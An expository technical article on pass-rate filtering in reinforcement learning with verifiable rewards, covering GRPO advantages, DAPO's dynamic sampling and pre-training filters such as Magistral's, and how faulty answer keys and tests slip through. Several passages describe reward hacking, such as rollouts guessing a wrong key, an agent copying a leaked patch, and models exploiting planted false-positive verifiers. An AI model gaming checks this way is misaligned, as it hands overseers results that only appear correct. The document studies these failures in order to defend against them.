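# Pass-rate filtering as a defense against unsolvable training items in reinforcement learning

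## Pass rates, group rewards and unsolvable training items

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program accepts or rejects each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them. RLVR replaces the reward model with a simple check, such as a comparison with an answer key. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

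All of this assumes that the check is correct. Training collections contain thousands of tasks, some with a wrong answer key or a broken test, and few developers read them all. Many training systems skip tasks on which all of the model's attempts fail, mainly to save computation. This should remove tasks that nobody can pass, along with those that are merely difficult. How well it does so depends on how the training system uses the check results to update the model.

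### Two items, from prompt to update

An item is one training task, made up of a prompt and the answer key or tests used to grade it. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its math dataset. The task is to find the smallest possible value of x given x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, write it in the form k − m√n, and report k + m + n. The key is 19. In training, the model produces a group of, say, eight rollouts, each a separate attempt with its own reasoning. The verifier, an automatic check, extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with 19. In the simplest scheme, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The training algorithm then uses those eight rewards to adjust the model's weights.

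A coding item works the same way but involves more steps. SWE-Gym is a collection of programming tasks drawn from GitHub, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited test by test in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. One of its items concerns Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The prompt consists of a snapshot of the code and an issue, which is a user's bug report. The user reports that removing a nonexistent permission in Moto raises no error, whereas the real service raises a ResourceNotFoundException. A rollout here is a whole working session in which the model reads files, runs commands, edits code and produces a patch. The verifier applies the patch and runs tests that the model never saw. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

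The share of rollouts that the verifier accepts is the item's pass rate.

### What a group of eight contributes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, never uses a reward on its own. It compares each rollout with the others in its group. If the group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

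$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the bad steps of an accepted solution along with the good ones.

Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts, with a reward of 1 for each accepted rollout and 0 for each rejected one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

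| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

In the top and bottom rows, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the verifier rejects all eight rollouts, for example, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes; adding a small constant to the denominator, as in the version that Gupta and Joshi give, has the same effect. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that when every advantage is zero, the part of the training objective that depends on reward is constant, so its gradient is zero whatever the model's weights are. Only the KL penalty remains, an optional term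 that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, and it carries no information about the item.

The same is true of a group in which all eight pass. The scale of the reward doesn't matter either. Yu and colleagues give −1 for a wrong answer, and eight rewards of −1 cancel as completely as eight zeros. This argument covers only pure pass/fail rewards, since a reward with other ingredients, such as a length penalty, can still vary among eight failures. A group of equal rewards is a zero-variance group, and one with mixed rewards is a gradient-carrying group. The rollouts in a zero-variance group take as long to generate as any others, and each such group leaves fewer items contributing to the update, which makes the update noisier.

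An item that no rollout can pass therefore gives GRPO no learning signal, with or without a filter. Much of the case for pass-rate filtering as a defense depends on this arithmetic.

### How an item comes to be unsolvable

From here on, an unsolvable item is one where legitimate work can't reliably earn the reward because the answer key, tests, problem statement or environment is faulty.

The circle problem shows how a wrong key can arise. Yu and colleagues wanted integer answers, which are easy to compare, so they had a language model rewrite their items. They give the original key for this problem as 11 − 2√6. But completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle of radius 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. Either the key or the equation contains an error. Training on the original pair would have given every correct rollout a reward of 0. The rewritten item's key is still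 correct, but only by luck, because 11 + 2 + 6 and 11 + 6 + 2 both equal 19. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for advanced science and math questions, also reports incorrect and inconsistent keys in its own training data.

The counterpart in code is a test that rejects correct fixes. The hidden tests for the Moto item require the exact error message "No policy is associated with the given resource," which does not appear in the issue. A solution that raises the right error with different wording fixes the bug but gets no reward.

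Sometimes the prompt lacks information that anyone would need to solve the item. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes coding items whose instructions are only a few words long and others that refer to private Slack discussions. It also reports tests of functions unrelated to the stated task and tests with a typo in the expected output. A missing requirement can be hard to distinguish from an overly strict test. For example, one can repair the Moto item either by loosening the test or by adding the message to the issue.

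Finally, the environment may be broken. Zhang and colleagues screened out items on which the developers' own reference fix fails, items whose tests need a network connection that the sandbox lacks, and items with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Flaky tests can give identical patches different rewards, in which case the group produces a gradient that is just noise.

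### False negatives, false positives and shortcuts

A false negative is a correct solution that the verifier rejects. The simplest example Gupta and Joshi give is a string comparison that treats "0.5" as different from "1/2". A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. They cite an audit of math verifiers that found one that accepts answers off by one when the key is 10,000 or larger. The circle problem can produce both errors. A rollout that wrongly ends with 11 − 2√6 still gives 19 and passes. If a rollout correctly finds 11 − √72 but doesn't simplify it, it gives 11 + 1 + 72 = 84 and fails, even though the prompt doesn't require the simplest form.

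A shortcut is a way to pass the verifier without doing the intended task. A model that guesses 19 has taken one, and so has a coding agent that finds the developers' published patch online and copies it, even though the patch is correct. The Qwen Team counts such passes as false positives at the level of behavior. It separates them from ordinary false positives, which result from tests that check too little, because here the agent actively looks for the leaked solution. Obtaining reward this way is usually called reward hacking, especially once training reinforces the habit.

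### A zero pass rate and a faulty item

A never-solved item is one with no accepted rollout among those sampled. This depends on the model and the number of attempts, so a never-solved item is not necessarily unsolvable. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the base model failed the Moto item in all eight attempts, then passed in seven of eight after they added one sentence with the required message. The original failures were therefore caused by the missing message, not by difficulty. A sound olympiad problem beyond the model's reach would also have had a pass rate of zero.

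The slide in the other direction is worse, I.e. assuming that an item with some passes must be sound.

Many faulty items reject only some correct solutions. One item from pandas, a Python library for data tables, is based on an issue requesting the deprecation of one form of input. The issue proposes no wording for the warning, but the hidden test requires the original developers' sentence verbatim. The base model passes in two of eight attempts. In one training group that Zhang and colleagues examined, all eight rollouts added a warning, but only two reproduced the expected sentence and passed, while four others failed on the wording alone. The formula above gives the two +1.73 and the four −0.58. The update therefore favors recall of a particular sentence over the repair, even though the item looks ideal for training from its pass rate alone.

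Nor does a faulty item with a zero pass rate have to stay at zero. Another Moto item asks for a change to one function, while its tests also demand the change in a second function that the issue never mentions. The base model never solved it. During training it came up in five groups, 40 rollouts in all. Thirty of those did what the issue asked and failed only the test of the second function. One rollout changed the second function as well, and passed. Four groups contributed nothing, and the fifth rewarded work that nobody had requested. (Zhang and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages and not their sign.)

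### Why one bad pass is worse than none

Suppose an item has a wrong key that a guess can match. Seven rollouts work the problem properly, reach the true answer and get 0. The eighth guesses and matches the key. It receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven receive −0.38 each. This makes guessing slightly more likely, so the next visit to the item is more likely to include a guess that matches the key, and the cycle repeats until guessing is common. If the guess had missed, the item would have used some computation and changed nothing.

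Controlled experiments support this asymmetry. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually performed about as well as with a clean verifier. False positives, however, did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below the clean level. When the word was "python", the models began writing imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy collapsed even though false positives were very rare at first. Gupta and Joshi report the accuracy as 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier.

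These planted errors applied to every item in the training set, and correct answers still earned reward in the false-positive runs. A few bad items among thousands of good ones would presumably do far less harm, but the direction of the effects carries over. A model can learn to avoid a consistent false negative if some correct solutions still pass, whereas it can learn to exploit a false positive that it can trigger at will.

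### Two places to put a filter

Some filters act at each training step. The best-known is DAPO's dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose attempts all pass or all fail and samples more items until the batch is full. Others act before training, when developers run a model on the whole collection and keep the items whose pass rate falls within a set range. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 20 to 80% as a common choice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained over a decentralized network of computers, describes using both kinds of filter.

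A filter applied at each step measures the current model, so an item that it drops today can come back next week. Dropping an all-fail group leaves the gradient unchanged because that group already contributed zero. The filter affects training through the replacement items, which may include faulty ones that the model occasionally passes. A filter applied before training relies on one measurement, usually of a weaker model than the one that training will produce, and it removes items for the whole run unless the developers measure again. This removes faulty items that were never solved before any rollout can find a shortcut, but it also removes sound items that were too difficult for the model when it was measured.

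Some evidence suggests that pass-rate filtering is not enough. *DeepVision-103K* (2026), which describes a collection of math problems with images, reports that 99,000 items remained after pass-rate filtering. A further check with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash removed 22,000 of them for garbled text, images that did not match the text, or answer keys that disagreed with Gemini's own solutions. Some of the 22,000 were surely sound items that Gemini misjudged. Still, a model trained without the extra check averaged 67.9% on math tests, compared with 70.1% for one trained with it.

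Evaluating any such filter therefore means finding out whether it removes the unsolvable items, how many hard but sound items it discards along with them, and whether it keeps items that a model passes only by a shortcut.

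## DAPO's dynamic sampling

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models, along with its code and data. One of its four changes to GRPO is dynamic sampling, which at each training step drops items whose rollouts all pass or all fail. This filter always drops an impossible item that no rollout can pass. But an impossible item that the model sometimes passes by a shortcut gets through as often as a sound item with the same pass rate.

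### From sampling to update

Each step starts with a batch of items from the training collection. *DAPO* describes a setup with 512 items per batch and 16 rollouts per item, so the model writes 8,192 solutions for each batch. The verifier grades every solution. The algorithm then discards the items with 0 or 16 accepted rollouts and moves the rest into a buffer. If the buffer is still too small, the algorithm draws another batch and repeats these steps with the same model. Once the buffer is full, it computes the advantages and updates the weights.

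Suppose an update needs 512 items, and 40% of items are currently all-pass or all-fail. A first batch of 512 leaves about 307 usable items, so the algorithm has to sample a second batch to get the other 205. The filter acts after grading, so it doesn't save the compute used to generate the discarded rollouts, but it ensures that every item in the update contributes to the gradient.

In the training objective, the rule appears as a constraint on the group:

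$$0 < \left|\{\, o_i : o_i \text{ matches the key } a \,\}\right| < G$$

Here o₁ to o_G are the rollouts, a is the answer key and G is the group size, 16. The constraint depends only on how many rollouts match the key, so a group can satisfy it even if the key is wrong.

Dynamic sampling also counts answers that match the key, not rewards. This matters because DAPO adds a length penalty to the reward, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to a full point at 20,480. Sixteen failures on an impossible item can therefore have unequal rewards. If fifteen rollouts stay under 16,384 tokens and one runs over, GRPO's formula gives the long one an advantage of −3.9 and each of the others +0.26, however small the penalty. Without the filter, the impossible item would train the model to give shorter wrong answers. Dropping an all-fail group normally changes nothing, but here it prevents a bad update,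 and dynamic sampling does drop the group because none of the sixteen answers matches the key.

### A steady gradient

Yu and colleagues argue for dynamic sampling mostly because of easy items. As training goes on, the model passes more items in all 16 attempts. Those items have zero gradient, so fewer items contribute to each update. Dynamic sampling keeps that number constant and the gradient steady. The rule also filters out items the model fails in all 16 attempts, because their gradient is zero too. Yu and colleagues didn't design it to catch bad items, and their argument would be the same if every answer key in the collection were correct.

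DAPO addresses reward accuracy separately, by rewriting problems to have integer answers. This prevents the verifier from misreading a correct answer, but it does not correct an answer key that was already wrong, as the circle problem showed.

The DAPO paper measures the effect of each change by adding them to GRPO one at a time. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the test was AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam, with scores averaged over 32 runs. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Adding two changes to how training treats overlong answers, along with a looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability and a different way of averaging over tokens, brought this to 42%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%.

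This eight-point gain is the largest from any single addition, but it equals only two to three problems on this exam. The techniques were also added in just one order, and dynamic sampling might have been worth more or less if it had been added first. The extra rollouts add less time than one might expect, because in a system that waits for all rollouts before updating, the longest ones take up most of the time anyway. The model also needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

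### Three items and sixteen rollouts

In this example, there are three training items and rollouts are independent. Item A is sound but hard, and the model solves it in 2% of rollouts. Item B has a wrong answer key that no rollout matches. Item C also has a wrong key, but 2% of rollouts match it by a shortcut, such as guessing a small integer.

Item B fails all 16 times on every visit, so dynamic sampling always drops it. Items A and C survive a visit if at least one rollout passes. A single rollout fails with probability 0.98, and all 16 fail with probability 0.98¹⁶ = 0.724, so each of these two items survives with probability 0.276. In general, if each rollout passes with probability h, an item survives a visit with probability

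$$P(\text{survives}) = 1 - (1-h)^G$$

The exact formula also subtracts h^G, the chance that all the rollouts pass, but at 2% this is negligible. Over ten visits, or 160 rollouts, A and C each have a 96% chance of surviving the filter at least once if the model's chance of passing them stays the same.

| Chance that a rollout passes | Survives one visit | Survives at least one of ten visits |
|---|---|---|
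| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 2% | 28% | 96% |
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% |

Enlarging the groups to keep more hard problems also keeps more items that the model passes only through a rare shortcut. An item with a 2% chance of passing on each rollout survives the filter 15% of the time with 8 rollouts and 73% of the time with 64, whether it passes through a correct solution or a shortcut.

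When A or C survives, it has exactly one pass about 86% of the time. The mean reward is then 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the pass gets an advantage of +3.9 and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.26. On item A, this makes a correct solution to a hard problem more likely, while on item C it makes a guess more likely and fifteen other attempts less likely, some of which may have reached the true answer. The two updates are the same size because the formula uses only the rewards.

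If a collection has equal numbers of items like A, B and C, two thirds of it is faulty. Dynamic sampling reduces the faulty share of each batch to half by removing the B items, which had no effect on the model anyway with pass/fail rewards. The filter puts more groups that carry gradient into each update, but half of those groups still come from C items.

### When a dropped item comes back

An item dropped from a batch stays in the dataset, and the model will have changed by the time the item is sampled again. This is useful for sound items. If training on other problems raises the model's chance of solving an item from 2% to 10%, the filter goes from keeping it about one time in four to about four times in five.

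The same thing could happen to item B. Suppose the model picks up the habit of guessing small integers from items like C, and B's wrong key is a small integer. Once a guess has even a 0.5% chance of matching the key, B survives the filter on about 8% of visits. The first group to survive will probably contain a single pass, which gets an advantage of +3.9. From then on, B reinforces the habit, although the filter had always dropped it before.

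This is an inference from how the algorithm works, which the experiments in this section did not test. Testing it would require following particular impossible items through a training run to see how each one's first accepted rollout arose. The Moto item is only a partial precedent. A single training rollout passed it after the base model had never solved it, but nothing suggests that the rollout used a shortcut carried over from other items.

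Unlike an offline filter, dynamic sampling can't prevent this without a record of how often an item has failed and a rule for retiring it.

### Narrower bands

DAPO's rule keeps every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a narrower range works better. Their argument starts from the gap between the current model and the best model that training could reach on an item while a KL penalty holds it near its starting point. They show that, to a second-order approximation, this gap is at least

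$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

where p is the item's pass rate and β is the strength of the penalty. The bound is highest at p = 0.5, which suggests training on items that the model passes about half the time. At p = 0.02 it is less than a tenth of its maximum. It depends on the pass rate alone, so an item that the model guesses half the time is worth as much by this measure as one that it solves half the time.

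The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on math problems, with 16 rollouts per item and batches refilled as in DAPO. Three of the settings were repeated with a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks.

| Pass rates that the filter keeps | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| Above 0 and below 1 (DAPO's rule) | 27.3 | 39.9 |
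| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 | – |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 | – |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 | 41.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 | – |
| Above 0 (drops only never-solved items) | 24.9 | – |

DAPO's own rule improves the results only slightly here. (The reported average of 27.3 may be an error, since the five scores in that row average 28.1.) Most of the improvement comes from narrowing the range of accepted pass rates. Training with the narrowest range surpassed plain GRPO's best validation result in less than half the steps, but it discarded so many groups that it could take much longer overall.

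In the last row, dropping only the never-solved items did worse than dropping nothing, although those items should have had no effect. This may be because Bae and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting and consistent use of English, so a group of sixteen wrong answers could still produce some gradient. The drop could also be due to chance, since nearly all of the 1.4 points come from one AIME problem and a lower score on AMC, another small competition test. The result is too weak to show that never-solved items are worth keeping.

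The 0.3 to 0.7 band keeps an item only if it gets between 5 and 11 passes out of 16. An item with a 2% pass chance reaches that range less than once in 80,000 visits, so the band removes item C almost completely. It also removes item A, which is hard but sound, until the model gets much better at it.

Pass-rate filtering usually keeps items that a model can often get right through a shortcut. A model that can't solve a true/false item will guess it right about half the time, whether or not the key is correct, and its pass rate will fall within the band on 92% of visits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for language models, noticed that models often reach the right true/false answer through faulty reasoning, and removed many such items before training. They filtered by the form of the answer, which can't be determined from a pass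 rate.

### Comparisons in which DAPO gained less

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no benefit from dynamic sampling. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, with 8 rollouts per item. Dynamic sampling raised the quantity that the algorithm optimizes but not accuracy on the game, which peaked around step 75 and then fell behind the run without dynamic sampling. Each step also took over 25% longer. His best overall results came from DAPO with dynamic sampling off.

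I would not put much weight on Lian's explanation. He argues that dynamic sampling can remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave the model to learn from the inferior ones, but DAPO's rule removes whole groups and never picks out responses within a group. If his code did what he describes, he tested a different method. If it followed DAPO's rule, his evidence comes from one small model on one game, which is still enough to show that the eight points on AIME don't carry over everywhere.

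The comparison by Liu and colleagues is less direct. They report that combining a modified advantage normalization with DAPO's averaging over tokens beat both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe on six math benchmarks. The recipes differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic sampling, but it does suggest that one can do without it.

One of their observations bears on item C. When nearly all rollouts in a group get the same reward, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it enlarges the update. If a group's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its advantages, a group with one pass in sixteen has 48% of the weight of a group with eight. Without the division, it would have 23%. GRPO's normalization therefore roughly doubles the relative weight of the groups in which a rare shortcut is most likely to appear, and dynamic sampling keeps all of them.

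### The asymmetry on hard prompts

A more recent criticism is that dynamic sampling makes poor use of rare successes. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, compare the average advantage of a rollout before and after the filter. Take a failed rollout on an item with pass chance p. The other G − 1 rollouts in its group all fail too with probability (1 − p)^(G−1), and in that case the failed rollout had an advantage of zero. The filter takes these zeros out of the average, which multiplies the average penalty for a failure by

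$$\alpha^- = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}$$

An accepted rollout gets a zero only when every rollout in its group passes. This hardly ever happens on a hard item, so the filter barely changes the average reward for accepted rollouts. With a pass rate of p = 0.1 and groups of 16, it multiplies that average by almost exactly 1 and the average penalty for rejected rollouts by 1.26. For items A and C, which have a pass rate of 2%, the penalty factor is 3.8. Gan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen and doesn't learn enough from the rare correct one.

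The theorem is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The averages change because the filter removes zeros, which never affected the model. In a surviving group with one pass and fifteen failures, the pass still gets +3.9 and the failures together get −3.9, as in GRPO. The objection that rare successes deserve more weight therefore applies to GRPO as much as to dynamic sampling.

Their remedy may still work. They double the advantage of each accepted rollout when fewer than half of its group pass. On seven math benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33.7% with GRPO, 34.6% with the full DAPO recipe and 39.6% with the doubling. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.7%, 41.5% and 46.9%. They picked the best checkpoint of each run and tracked progress on AIME 2024, which was also one of the seven benchmarks, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

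The remedy makes faulty items more harmful because it doubles the advantage of any accepted rollout on a hard item. The lucky guess on item C goes from +3.9 to +7.7, while the penalties stay the same. Gan and colleagues trained on DAPO's math collection, where integer answers reduce one source of error, and they didn't vary the quality of the answer keys. The same change could easily do more harm than good on a collection with many wrong keys that a model can guess.

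### Training on wrong keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier reports that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. They checked one of the datasets behind that claim and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong keys were correct. After removing these, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model on the remaining 12,769 problems with wrong keys. It scored 8 to 10% lower than a model trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

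Zhu and Kang then made half of the keys wrong and tried five improved algorithms. Two of them, DAPO and TIS, use dynamic sampling. TIS also corrects for differences between the software that generates the rollouts and the software that trains on them. Zhu and Kang included dynamic sampling because it might filter out failures due to wrong keys, but it didn't help noticeably. None of the five algorithms improved on plain GRPO by more than 2% on all benchmarks at once, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3% below GRPO with clean data. Since DAPO and TIS combine dynamic sampling with other changes, the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, but any large benefit should have shown up in their scores.

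This is largely because each wrong key was an answer that the base model itself had given in error, so the model could match it easily. During training, its average reward on entirely wrong keys was about two and a half times its average on clean ones. These items are like item C but with a much higher pass chance. They would pass DAPO's filter on most visits, and many would also fall within a narrower band. If most bad keys in a collection were typos that the model never reproduces, many more items would be like B, and a pass-rate filter should do better than it did here.

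It is less clear how dynamic sampling handles errors by human annotators. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 items from BIRD, a collection of questions to translate into database queries, and corrected them. Models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1% lower than models trained on the corrected ones. The algorithmic fix they tried on this set was a reward correction based on known error rates, so it provides little evidence about dynamic sampling.

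Zhu and Kang also trained on random keys, such as an arbitrary integer between 1 and 1,000. These should be closest to item B, because a rollout would match one only by accident. After this training, the model's accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. They used plain GRPO, and their stated objective has no KL penalty, so a group in which every rollout failed contributed nothing to training. If their code matched that objective, the damage came from groups in which some rollout happened to match its random key. Dynamic sampling would have kept all of those groups except any in which all sixteen rollouts matched.

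## Magistral and other filters applied before training

Mistral released its first reasoning models in June 2025, along with a report called *Magistral*. The company had collected about 700,000 math problems but trained on only 38,000, removing most of the others by pass rate before training began. Unlike DAPO's dynamic sampling, a filter applied before training removes an item for the whole run, based on one model's results at one time.

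### Grading the pool twice

Mistral first removed problems that a program can't easily check, such as proofs and questions with several parts. It also rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model has to produce the answer itself. These steps reduced the dataset from 699,000 items to 501,000.

Mistral Large 2 then attempted every problem 16 times. Mistral dropped the problems it never solved and those it solved at a high rate, and used the rest to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. This second model served only as a better grader. It attempted the entire original pool, again 16 times per problem, including the problems Mistral Large 2 had never solved. Mistral then removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved. After a last check on the answer keys, 38,000 problems remained, or 7.6% of the 501,000. The published table gives only this total, so one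 can't tell how many of the other 463,000 were too easy, never solved or suspected of having a wrong key.

Mistral graded the problems twice because the weaker model alone would have discarded many difficult ones as unsolvable. Suppose Mistral Large 2 solves a sound problem in 1% of attempts and the trained grader solves it in 15%. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁶ = 0.85 for the first model and 0.85¹⁶ = 0.07 for the second. Mistral Large 2 would therefore probably discard this problem, while the trained grader would probably keep it.

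The filter removes an item that no model can pass, however good the grader is. The effect on items with a wrong but guessable answer key is harder to predict. A better grader should match the wrong key less often because it reaches the true answer more often. But Mistral trained this grader on the items that survived the first round, before checking any keys. This is speculative, but if some of those items rewarded guessing, the grader may have learned to guess, and it would then pass more such items in the second round.

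Bae and colleagues also tried filtering before training, keeping items with pass rates from 20 to 80%. Measuring pass rates with a separate model gave better test scores on average than measuring them with the model to be trained, though not on every benchmark. Either way, the improvement over plain GRPO was at most 2.1%, less than they got from filtering at each step.

Mistral also filtered during training, dropping groups whose rewards were all equal. DAPO's rule counts correct answers, whereas the formula in *Magistral* compares rewards, which have several parts. A rollout gets 0.1 for the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer, and 0.1 for reasoning in the user's language, minus up to 0.1 for excessive length. Sixteen wrong answers can therefore get different rewards and stay in the batch. Training on them would mostly teach the model about format and length, so the damage is probably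 small, but removing never-solved items beforehand does have an effect under this rule.

### When most samples agree on a different answer

In its last check on the keys, Mistral discards an item if a majority of the 16 samples give the same final answer and that answer differs from the key. In such cases the key is probably wrong.

Items that no sample matched have already been removed, so the check matters only for items that passed between one and seven times, which a pass-rate filter would keep. Suppose the true answer to a problem is 24 but the key lists 42. Of 16 samples, eleven give 24, two give 42 and three give other answers. With a pass rate of 2/16, this looks like a good hard problem. Training on it would reward the two wrong answers and penalize the eleven correct ones, but the majority check removes it.

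How often the check catches a wrong answer key depends on how good the grader is at the problem. If each sample reaches the true answer with probability 0.8, at least 9 of 16 will agree on it 99% of the time. At 0.6 this falls to 72%, and at 0.4 to 14%. The check therefore works well on easy problems that only look hard because the key is wrong, but it misses most wrong keys on problems that really are hard, where the samples scatter over many answers.

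It also misses a wrong key that matches a common mistake, since the majority answer then agrees with the key. Zhu and Kang used the base model's own errors as wrong keys, so it could often have missed those too.

The opposite error is to discard a sound item that contains a trap. If ten sampled answers miss the same special case and three handle it correctly, the majority answer contradicts a correct key, and the filter removes an item from which the model could learn a lot. Counting answers can't distinguish this case from the example with 24 and 42 above.

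For programming problems, Mistral used agreement among solutions to repair tests instead of discarding items. It ran each problem's collected solutions on all available tests and threw out tests on which their outputs disagreed too much. If the outputs agreed but no solution passed, Mistral assumed that the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the most common one. This seems safer than the math version because the collected solutions were supposed to be correct. But if they share a bug, the repaired test will expect the wrong output.

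### A weak grader and a strong one

Mistral used its first grader only as a step toward the second. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) instead compared two graders on every item when they built Guru, a collection of 92,000 items in math, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The weak grader was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the strong one a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and each attempted every item 16 times. They discarded items that the weak model passed at least 15 times as too easy, and items that the strong model never passed as "potentially noisy".

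A third rule removes every item that the weak model passes more often than the strong one. Cheng and colleagues found that the weak model often kept giving an answer that matched a wrong key, and they suspect that it had memorized the flawed question-answer pair in earlier training. Suppose the weak model passes such an item in 12 of 16 attempts (75%) and the strong model in 4 (25%). A filter that keeps items with pass rates of 20 to 80% would keep this one whichever model's pass rate it used, but comparing the two rates reveals the problem.

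But the rule also removes many sound items by chance. If both models have a 50% chance of passing an item, the weak model will score higher in 43% of cases.

Comparing the pass rates of a strong and a weak model also helps with true/false items, which easily survive a filter based on one pass rate. If both models can only guess, the gap between their pass rates will be close to zero. For science items, where they considered the data and the verifier less reliable, Cheng and colleagues kept an item only if the strong model's pass rate exceeded the weak model's by at least 0.5. A true/false item on which both models guess at random passes this test about once in 300 times. But the filters kept only 3,600 of 31,700 science items and probably discarded many sound ones. The gap also does not protect against shortcuts that the strong model is better at finding, such as looking up a leaked solution.

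In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a weak model to set a lower bound on difficulty and a strong model to set an upper bound. They started with 11.4 million math problems and removed duplicates, test problems and unsuitable questions, which left 3.3 million. They then kept only the 815,300 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without extended reasoning failed in all four attempts. Of these, they kept the 459,600 that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extended reasoning solved at least once in five attempts.

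The lower bound increases the share of problems with wrong answer keys. It removes easy problems that the small model solves, but it usually keeps easy problems with wrong keys, because correct solutions don't match those keys. If 3% of the 3.3 million problems had wrong keys that the small model never matched, they would make up 12% of the 815,300 that remained. The upper bound then has to remove them, and it misses any problem where one of the five attempts matches the wrong key. Gao and colleagues had at least removed multiple-choice and true/false questions beforehand to avoid lucky guesses.

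This dataset was built for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. A teacher model writes several solutions to each problem, and a verifier model accepts those that agree with the answer key. If the key is wrong, the verifier selects wrong solutions for the model to imitate.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on Z.ai's open model of that name, describes a similar rule for reinforcement learning. The math and science items are ones that the model's predecessor, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solves but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, can solve, so a pass rate of zero for GLM-4.7 is no reason to discard an item. When an outside model's answer matches the answer key, that is better evidence that the key is correct than a lucky match by the model in training, although different models can still share an error or guess the same small integer.

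### Claims about label noise

Coding tasks take more compute to attempt, and Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule for them in *SWE-Master*. Two teacher models attempted each task 3 to 12 times in total, and the researchers dropped tasks whose attempts all passed or all failed. They built a dataset for supervised fine-tuning this way and used tasks with the same distribution for reinforcement learning. The rule removes much of some collections. In SWE-Gym, for example, the teachers solved only 1,068 of 2,438 tasks at least once.

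| Pipeline | Items that it drops as never solved | How its developers describe them |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | No pass in 16 attempts by the trained grader | Too hard to learn from |
| Guru, by Cheng and colleagues | No pass in 16 attempts by the strong grader | Ambiguous, mislabeled or unsuitable for training |
| OpenDataArena, by Gao and colleagues | No pass in 5 attempts by the strong grader | Unsolvable, ambiguous or too difficult |
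| *SWE-Master* | No pass in 3 to 12 attempts by the teachers | Intractable |

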